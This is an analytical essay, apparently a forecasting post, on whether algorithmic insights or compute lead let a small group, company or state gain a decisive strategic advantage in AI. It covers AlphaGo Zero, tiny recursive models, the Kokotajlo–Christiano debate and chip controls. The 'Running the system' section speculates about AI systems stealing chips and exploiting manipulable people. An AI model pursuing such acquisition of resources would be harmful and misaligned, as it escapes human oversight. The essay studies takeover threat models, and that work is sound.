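Followers can also use better methods in larger training runs, as incumbents are expected to, if they can get the chips and pay for them. Moonshot has been doing this. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained the base model on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 3.5 times as much as K2.5. Moonshot then added more reinforcement learning, and Agent Arena's estimate of how far the model beats the average rose from 0.9% for K3 to 5.1% for K3.1 Pro. Paying for chips may become harder than getting them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn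 only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that leading Chinese researchers at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the Americans within three to five years at below 20%. Interconnects AI describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

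### Followers outside China

Mistral, a French developer, doesn't face the export controls that restrict Chinese companies. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch's index in May 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that score eight months earlier, and DeepSeek's updated V3 had scored 136.5 in March. Being allowed to buy the best chips evidently did not put Mistral ahead of DeepSeek. But this is one mid-sized model, and Epoch doesn't know how much compute Mistral used to train it, so its lower score may reflect less compute rather than weaker methods.

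American companies with far more compute than Mistral have not done consistently better than the Chinese developers. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, but Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released. Among the followers, then, the compute a company owns is a poor guide to how far behind it is. It may be a better guide to who can lead, since Epoch found that American developers had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023.

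## When could an insight be enough for a small group?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other followers all had access to thousands of chips, so their results are weak evidence about a group with almost none. For such a group to win a decisive lead from an insight, four conditions would have to hold together:

- The insight brings a dangerous or dominant capability within the group's compute budget.
- The group exploits the insight before others copy it.
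- Running the finished system also takes little compute.
- The capability gives the group real power, not only a high test score.

Many insights meet some of these conditions. Muon, for example, was cheap to develop, but it didn't make any dangerous capability achievable with eight chips.

### An overhang that reaches a home computer

In Bostrom's hardware overhang scenario, only "a final algorithmic invention" is missing, and it sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He thought a small group was more likely to make a critical breakthrough than to control most of the world's computing power. That seems right, but both could be very unlikely. The group would also need access to the spare hardware, which might be in data centres where it can't rent capacity.

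Byrnes gives reasons in *Foom & Doom 1* to expect that a gaming PC could run powerful AI once someone finds the right algorithm. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as running a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome, and people with that same design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a powerful and reasonably simple algorithm exists, and that nobody has worked it out yet.

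This is good evidence that such an algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that it would run on one GPU or that a small team would find it. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that anyone would find a much better method within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found one. Another replied that compute had only recently become cheap enough for the necessary training runs. If so, past failures are less discouraging, because earlier researchers may have had the right idea but been unable to test it.

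A small start-up could afford the compute for Byrnes's method under either of his estimates. He expects training from scratch to take perhaps a couple of weeks. A GPU that does $10^{14}$ useful operations per second would do about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ in two weeks, roughly a four-millionth of what xAI used for Grok 4. His looser estimate is a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. The largest of those models took a few times $10^{24}$ FLOP, so his method would need a few dozen such GPUs for two weeks.

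Byrnes explains why nobody has found the algorithm by pointing out that hard problems can have simple solutions. One of his examples is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. AI systems might also find a new learning algorithm, and then the companies that can run the most AI systems as researchers would probably find it first. Byrnes, however, expects language models to help with such research but not to do it themselves.

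### Would a weaker version work on a big cluster first?

A commenter called Ryan makes the best objection in the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that somebody will have an inefficient version of the new method before anyone has an efficient one, and that it will first be useful on an enormous cluster. He expects a developer with such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

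A rough calculation shows what this disagreement depends on. Let $R$ be the compute of the largest training run divided by that of the gaming GPU, and let $a$ be the factor by which the new method's efficiency improves each year. The developer with the largest cluster then reaches the capability earlier by

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln a} \text{ years}$$

With $R$ at about four million, this gives:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Head start for the largest developer |
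|---|---|
| 3× | 14 years |
| 10× | 6.6 years |
| 1,000× | 2.2 years |
| 1,000,000× | 1.1 years |
| All in one step | None |

Byrnes thinks the new method will go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years. That could happen only if efficiency improved about 2,000-fold a year, most of the improvement came at once, or nobody with a big cluster tried the method in time.

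He defends something close to the last two possibilities. He argues that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it would attract little attention or money, and by the time it did something impressive it would be almost finished. Another commenter objects that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. A third replies that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

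The transformer behaved as Ryan would expect, since it was somewhat better than its predecessor at small scale and far better on large clusters. Nobody knows whether a brain-like method would do the same. Byrnes's argument fails if it does, while Ryan's requires only a mediocre early version and one rich company willing to try it.

### How much compute did AlphaGo Zero use?

The best-known real example in this debate is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It used no human knowledge of how to play the game well, had a simpler design than earlier versions and became superhuman after three days. Hanson had expected capable systems to need many components from many companies. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program as evidence against this view because one laboratory had built it without them.

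Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs", Google's own AI chips, but that is the number it used to play, so it doesn't show that a small group could have built the program. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that DeepMind generated the practice games for training on 1,595 machines with 6,380 TPUs, and that renting these for the three-day run would have cost about $3 million. DeepMind also trained a larger version for about 40 days, which would have cost about $40 million with the same number of machines.

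OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts the training compute at 300,000 times that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and one such unit is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so

$$C \approx 300{,}000 \times 0.0058 \times 8.64 \times 10^{19} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as the transformer, which was published the same year, and it aimed for its estimates to be right within a factor of two or three. AlphaGo Zero was therefore a simple idea that DeepMind ran on a scale few others could have matched, which fits the complementarity argument rather well. Yudkowsky allowed that Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise might have stopped others from building it.

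The barrier fell quickly. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's next version, reached the same level a year later with an eighth of the compute. At the same rental price, that would cut the cost of the three-day run to less than 400,000 dollars. But by then DeepMind had had a superhuman program for a year.

AlphaGo Zero's training also gives some evidence of how much more compute a human-level system would need to become far better than people. In Ryan's reading of DeepMind's results, one version went from the level of about the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of training. He estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If human-level AI needed one gaming GPU and the same multiple applied, a small group could pay for the extra compute.

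But Ryan expects slower gains once AI matches top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute. He puts the whole gain needed to reach strongly superhuman AI at about 5.5 standard deviations, which would take nearly 40,000 times the compute if that rate applied throughout. Strongly superhuman AI might then be out of a small group's reach, even if Byrnes's estimate for human-level AI is right.

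### One large advance

Hanson replied that a single big gain should hardly change estimates of how lumpy AI progress is. He compared it to an unusually large earthquake, which is weak evidence about how earthquakes are distributed. He said two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

How much one event should matter depends on how surprising it was. Suppose a gain the size of AlphaGo Zero's has a 20% chance of occurring in a given year if AI progress is lumpy, and a 5% chance if it is smooth. Someone who gave lumpy progress a 10% chance should raise that to 31% after one such gain and to 64% after two. If the chance under smooth progress were 15%, one gain would raise the estimate only to 13%. Hanson's small update is reasonable if, as he claims, computing had produced gains of that size for decades, so he and Yudkowsky really disagree about how unusual AlphaGo Zero was.

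In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson accepts that a small team working in secret can sometimes greatly improve a product with a single innovation, though he thinks most innovation comes from detailed practice. Even a large innovation does not necessarily give an advantage to the team that finds it. Google, for example, developed the transformer but was slow to exploit it.

### Tiny models that beat large ones

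A few very small models have beaten language models thousands of times their size, though only on puzzles. Their main test is ARC-AGI, in which a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) described HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. They trained it on about 1,000 examples and called it a step toward "general-purpose reasoning systems".

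Four months later Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, got better results from a simpler network with 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model or TRM. It keeps a draft answer $y$ and a scratchpad $z$ for each puzzle $x$. The same two-layer network $f$ updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer once:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \;\; \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

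TRM does this three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds, so a puzzle can pass through the equivalent of 672 layers. It has very few parameters but uses each many times. Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than 600 dollars at two dollars per chip-hour.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
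| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini-high | Not public | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Grok 4 was already well ahead of both small models when Jolicoeur-Martineau published these figures. The comparison also favours the small models, because they train on the example pairs from the test puzzles (though not on the answers), while a language model usually hasn't trained on any part of a puzzle before attempting it.

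*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which it calls impressive for the model's size, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size, in the same training setup, came within about five points of HRM, so the two-module design contributed little. Letting the model revise its answer helped much more, with a single revision adding 13 points. When the researchers trained HRM only on the examples from the evaluation tasks, without the other 560 tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. Most of its skill therefore came from fitting those particular puzzles.

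TRM has similar limits. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version that scored 40%. Its score fell to 29.25% when it answered each puzzle once instead of voting over 1,000 altered copies. The model also learns an identification code for each puzzle during training, and it solved nothing when given a wrong or blank code. A developer would have to train it again to use it on a new kind of puzzle.

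Researchers have since improved these models considerably. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with 13.6 million parameters. Repeated revision also helps on some puzzles. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), models with loops corrected more of the grid over 16 steps, while models without loops did not improve. But on the harder ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports single-digit scores for small networks and 70 to 80% for frontier language models. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) concludes that hard Sudoku tests a "fundamentally different axis" of ability from the one that general-purpose models are good at.

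The follow-up work that *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reviewed in November was still mostly about puzzles. The main exception is *HRM-Text*, a billion-parameter language model that Sapient Intelligence (2026), the company behind HRM, trained for about $1,500 and released openly in May. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and performed about as well as open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that used an estimated 96 to 432 times as much compute.

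If that ratio held at the frontier, it would be larger than any gain Amodei describes, but there are reasons to doubt it would. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient so that the finished models are cheap to run, which makes it easy to match them with less training compute. HRM-Text also learned only from instructions paired with responses. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* lists their source as structured public datasets. Larger models may have written some of the responses. GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU in 2023. So by late 2026 the approach had carried over to general language tasks at small scale, but not near the frontier.

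### Running the system

A group that has trained a human-level system also needs compute to run it. One copy does roughly the work of one person. Byrnes thinks each copy would need about one gaming GPU, so a group with 100 GPUs would have 100 tireless workers. He describes superintelligence as like a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and a million copies would need something like a million GPUs even at ordinary speed.

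Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies, and the group could try to rent some of them. Suppose a copy costs 2 dollars an hour to run and earns 20 dollars an hour doing remote work. If the group spends all its income on more chips and customers pay monthly, the number of copies grows tenfold each month, from 100 to a million in four months. In practice, the group would have to find work for a million copies, and its demand would drive up the price of chips long before then. Stealing chips would avoid the cost. Byrnes points out that the first system to steal some would be better able to steal more, but large thefts might also alert the owners.

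Even if training takes almost no compute, compute still matters for running many copies of the model. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so if its owner learned the method, the owner could run more than a million copies almost immediately.

The number and quality of copies also determine whether the capability gives the group real power. Byrnes uses the term "free energy" for opportunities that nobody has exploited yet, such as profitable trades, poorly secured chips and people who are easy to manipulate. A million copies with the ability of geniuses could exploit many of these, but a hundred with the ability of competent office workers could not. TRM's skill at Sudoku would not help with any of them. A narrower system might be enough if it were exceptionally good at breaking into computers, because the group could use it to get both money and chips.

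### Why wouldn't an incumbent gain too?

If a method needs so little compute that a small group can use it, an incumbent can use it with a million times more. The small group keeps its advantage only if the extra compute doesn't help or the incumbent gets the method too late.

Extra compute doesn't help near a performance ceiling, or when there is too little data. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled TRM's layers and halved the number of scratchpad updates to keep the computation about equal, accuracy on hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects the larger network overfitted, meaning it learned the few training examples too closely. But an incumbent can catch up at a ceiling as soon as it has the method, so a ceiling can't protect a lead for long. Byrnes also doesn't expect a ceiling anywhere near human ability. He thinks brain-like systems could improve a great deal with more neurons,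 more speed and more copies, all of which take compute.

Secrecy is more promising for the group. A team that can train on its own hardware doesn't have to persuade investors, rent a cluster or sell a product, so it has fewer occasions to reveal what it has found. Byrnes thinks a system trained this way might reach superintelligence before anybody deployed it. However, he also thinks the researchers most likely to find the method are now publishing their small experiments and code. If they keep doing so, many other people will have most of the method. An idea that needs little compute can also spread quickly once it is public. Within four months of HRM's publication, a researcher at another company had simplified and improved it.

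The group would also need to act quickly. Because it doesn't have to wait for compute, its exclusive lead lasts until rivals learn the method. If that takes six months and the number of copies grows tenfold each month, the group would have a million copies two months before any incumbent could start. If the number grows threefold each month, the group would have about 73,000 copies when the owner of a site like Colossus 2 could switch on a million.

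## Could complementarity give the largest developer or a state a decisive advantage?

A small group with a secret method has to find chips before an incumbent learns the method, but an incumbent that makes the discovery itself already has the chips. The complementarity argument is therefore no reason to doubt that the developer with the most compute would win a decisive lead if it also had the best insight. The only obstacle would be its rivals' ability to catch up.

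### A private insight on top of a compute lead

In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute discovered a method worth 3×. Suppose that the leader discovers it instead and keeps it secret. Its advantage in effective compute is then

$$\frac{E_{\text{leader}}}{E_{\text{follower}}} = \frac{A_{\text{leader}}}{A_{\text{follower}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{leader}}}{C_{\text{follower}}} = 3 \times 10 = 30$$

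The two advantages multiply, and the delays they cause add up. The table shows how long after the leader a rival reaches the same capability, assuming that everyone's compute grows 4.1× a year and shared algorithms improve 3× a year, as in the comparison of American and Chinese developers. In the last column, the rival learns the insight six months after the leader reaches the capability and can use it at once.

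| Leader's compute compared with the rival's | Private insight | Advantage in effective compute | Delay if the rival never learns the insight | Delay if it learns after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3× | 3× | 5 months | 5 months |
| 2× | None | 2× | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10× | None | 10× | 11 months | 11 months |
| 10× | 3× | 30× | 16 months | 11 months |
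| 10× | 20× | 200× | 25 months | 11 months |

Keeping an insight secret for six months doesn't further delay a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, because that rival would be short of chips during those months anyway. The insight still lets the leader reach the capability sooner. But the same secrecy nearly doubles the delay for a rival with half the leader's compute, so secrets should matter most between companies with similar budgets.

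An insight might also help its owner get more compute. If a method triples what a chip-hour is worth to one company, that company can outbid its rivals for almost any chip on the market. Tom Davidson describes this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), in which a company gets ahead for a while, perhaps by being the first to automate its AI research, and uses the lead to buy most of the world's AI compute. Rivals that own their chips or have long contracts wouldn't have to give up that compute, so the company would mainly be bidding for new chips.

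### Kokotajlo, Christiano and the cost of hoarding

Paul Christiano expected AI to change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects contributing. Many people took this to mean that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture but gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

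He began with wars, guessing that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910, so a 30-year lead in technology was enough for a decisive advantage in that era. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and he thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology.

People often objected that one project would then have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project either publishes its ideas or hoards them, and can use its own ideas plus all the public ones. If the rest of the world finds 90 ideas a year and publishes them, while the leader finds 10 and hoards them, the leader has 100 new ideas to work with and everyone else has 90, even though the leader made only a tenth of the discoveries.

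He didn't expect leaks to speed up as much as research, since spies and leakers would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. This also fits the complementarity argument, because the Soviets had to produce the plutonium as well as copy the design. Similarly, one commenter argued that if Germany had had tanks in 1910, they would soon have run out of fuel because the industry of the time couldn't have supplied them.

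Christiano's main reply was that companies let others use their inventions because customers pay, and that this income funds more inventions. A project that refuses to sell has less to spend, so it falls behind in compute. It would also need income to buy other people's technology, some of which isn't free. If its inventions made it far more productive than everyone else, it could come to dominate just by selling products.

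Kokotajlo asked whether one project might still have more compute than the others. Christiano distinguished having more than any single rival from having more than all of them together. He argued that the latter would require a large share of the world's spending, which an alliance of governments could manage but a company could not. If a project with a small share of the world's compute could win just by being the biggest, he added, investors would have an enormous incentive to pool their money in a bigger one, and he wanted an explanation of why they wouldn't.

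Kokotajlo thought investors could fund a project for about five years, as they had funded DeepMind while it lost around a billion dollars a year. But this would be harder in the fast-growing economy both men imagined. If spending on AI grows tenfold a year, a fixed budget that starts as 10% of the total falls to 0.1% after two years. Kokotajlo accepted that this was a problem for his scenario.

The discussion produced two ways a project could keep its discoveries secret and still be funded. A company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Or a government could tax the whole economy and give the money to a secret project. That project's budget would grow as fast as the economy, and it could still use whatever the taxed companies published. Christiano had already agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but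 he doubted that a company could.

### Kokotajlo's correction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), published in January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of his earlier argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them, like a lead in ideas, grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars, so the distance may still grow slightly but the gap in seconds shrinks.

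For example, suppose the leader has hoarded 30 ideas and its follower gains 10 a year, which gives the leader a three-year lead. Research then becomes about ten times faster, and 100 new ideas appear each year. The leader finds and hoards 10 of them, and the other 90 are public. Because the follower can now gain 90 ideas a year, the leader's original 30 give it a lead of only four months. After three years at this pace, the leader has hoarded 60 ideas, which is a lead of eight months.

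Kokotajlo estimates that a tenfold speed-up requires a three-year lead, or 270 hoarded ideas. The leader falls far short of that. If it made 30% of the discoveries instead of 10%, it would have 120 hoarded ideas after three years, and its lead over a follower gaining 70 a year would be about 21 months. Kokotajlo thought that 30% of the relevant research in one company would probably be enough. This arithmetic is less favourable to the leader, but it ignores that having more ideas can speed up the search for new ones.

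The correction brought Kokotajlo much closer to Christiano's view, because it meant a leader would need a large share of all progress, and that presumably takes a large share of the money and compute. Kokotajlo still had an important reservation, that small organizations often gain control of large ones. A company would not have to fight the American government if it could take it over from within, using AI to lobby and campaign.

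### Which of them was right about 2026?

Christiano was closer to right about budgets. The $145 billion that Meta planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026 is about 0.1% of world output, and Meta was not clearly among the leaders in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also had enormous computing plans. In 2019, a commenter noted that a project spending $1 billion a year was about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. Meta's budget accounts for about seven of those doublings, leaving about ten, and several rivals are growing alongside it.

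Kokotajlo had imagined that the leading companies would go quiet, supported by huge investments or government money. They did go quiet about their methods, but they sell access to their models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they needed to show investors a growing business. Selling access while keeping methods secret follows the model of Google's search engine, and it removes most of the financial penalty for hoarding. It doesn't remove the risk of copying, since a customer can use a model's answers to train another model (distillation). It also gives no leading company an advantage over another that does the same.

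Companies also hold back some capabilities. Axios reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. A company that keeps a whole model to itself loses sales, but it can use the model for its own research, so its lead could grow without the public knowing.

There is now also some evidence about unreleased models. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The rivals reached a powerful capability at about the same time, and neither had to copy the other. If one of them had kept its discovery secret, it still would not have been the only company with the capability for long.

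The length of the gap is unclear because the companies are withholding the exact dates and their methods. "Recent months" could mean a gap of two weeks or half a year, and two weeks might have been enough for an attacker to break into other people's systems. The companies may also have found different weaknesses. Both have enormous amounts of compute, so the case supports the idea that large rivals keep each other in check, but it provides no evidence that a developer with a tenth of their compute would have found anything.

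The companies promptly told the American government, and they say they have consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. So one government learned what both companies had found before either told the public. Competition between companies does much less to limit a state that can collect their discoveries.

### A state or an alliance

A government could combine inputs that no single company has all of. If the US government made American developers pool their secret methods, it could use them on a large part of the roughly 72% of AI compute that Epoch AI places in the United States. With seven times China's compute and a private insight worth 3×, such a project would be about 15 months ahead by the formula above, compared with nine months from the compute alone. Taxes could pay for more compute. A tenth of US GDP is about $3 trillion a year, roughly 20 times Meta's infrastructure budget,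 though chip factories couldn't supply that much equipment quickly.

Davidson's essay considers whether a country could win by economic growth, without a war. Once AI and robots can do most work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Larger economies then grow faster, and in his simplest model output follows

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the starting output and $k$ is a constant. Take an alliance with 60% of world output, which makes it 1.5 times as large as everyone else together. By the time its own economy has grown tenfold, it is six times as large.

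In the same model, a country or alliance needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25%, so the other 75% would outgrow it if they traded freely among themselves. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

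The weakest part of the argument is the model's assumption that technology does not spread between the two sides. American companies would earn a lot by selling AI to factories abroad, which would then make the new machines. Forethought therefore concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology. Davidson thinks the most likely version of this is a US-led alliance that extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

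Kokotajlo expects copying to be less of an obstacle. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argued that if one country's AI systems are making progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers will still take months to dissect its products, which will be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that the foreigners would have AI too, and he saw no reason for it to speed up invention more than copying. Kokotajlo agreed that this holds if both sides have similar AI, but he was thinking of a country six months ahead, whose rivals would have to copy with much worse AI.

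He considered an example in which Israel had a six-month lead and 5% of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, but he dropped this example partway through because he thought the United States would catch up pretty fast with that much compute. To make the scenario work, he had to assume that the United States would need another six months regardless.

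A single company would also be short of factories and machines. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI buys $1 trillion worth of them, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion worth. If the company's machines could double their own number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. He originally thought this unlikely, estimating that each doubling would take about a year, but later found it more plausible because the AI systems would be far beyond human level. Without such machines, the company would have to work with firms that already have the equipment, such as the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. Those firms could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the company in second place.

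### Chip controls

An employee can take an insight to another company, but not a data centre. If compute and insights are complements, controlling chips therefore limits the damage from every leak. In the table, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute stays about 11 months behind even after learning everything the leader knows.

Renting chips is the obvious way around controls on shipping them. In November the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,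 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to qualifying American-owned buyers. By the earlier estimate, losing rented chips could add about three months to Chinese developers' lag.

By the same reasoning, the controls are riskier than they first look. Keeping compute scarce for one side helps the other combine the best methods with the most chips, which could give it a decisive advantage. Supporters may see that as the purpose, at least if the advantage goes to democracies. But the controls don't restrain the largest American developers, and the exemption lets American-owned companies keep building in the five countries. Anyone worried about any decisive lead, not just a Chinese one, would also want some oversight of those developers.

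### Oversight of the largest developers

Oversight is easier if dangerous capabilities appear first in a few companies with very large data centres. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results. Cloud providers could check who their large customers are and shut down a harmful system quickly. Monitoring compute also helps after training, because the number of chips a developer has limits how many copies of a model it can run. Since companies now use models they haven't released, testing would have to begin well before a public launch.

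The main objection is that the access effect limits how long this works, which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge with the phrase "at least for a time". Suppose that a capability first takes $10^{27}$ FLOP and that algorithms improve 3× a year. The capability takes about $10^{26}$ FLOP after two years and about $10^{25}$ after four. A rule that covers only training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP would miss new models with the capability after about two years. Lowering the limit to $10^{25}$ would help for about two more years, but the government would have many more developers to watch. If a company publishes a model's parameters, the capability spreads immediately.

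Some dangerous systems may not need much compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about $10^{20}$ FLOP to train, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Rules for the largest developers would not cover such tools.

Oversight can still be worth having if defenders use the time it gives them. The cryptography case is a fairly good example, because the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards and defenders can safely switch to those. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Everyone else can start now, before more developers have models that can find the same flaws.

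Defence may be harder in biology, because even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think governments might then have to stop the capability from spreading. That would leave it with the few developers that already had it, which would give governments more reason to watch them closely.
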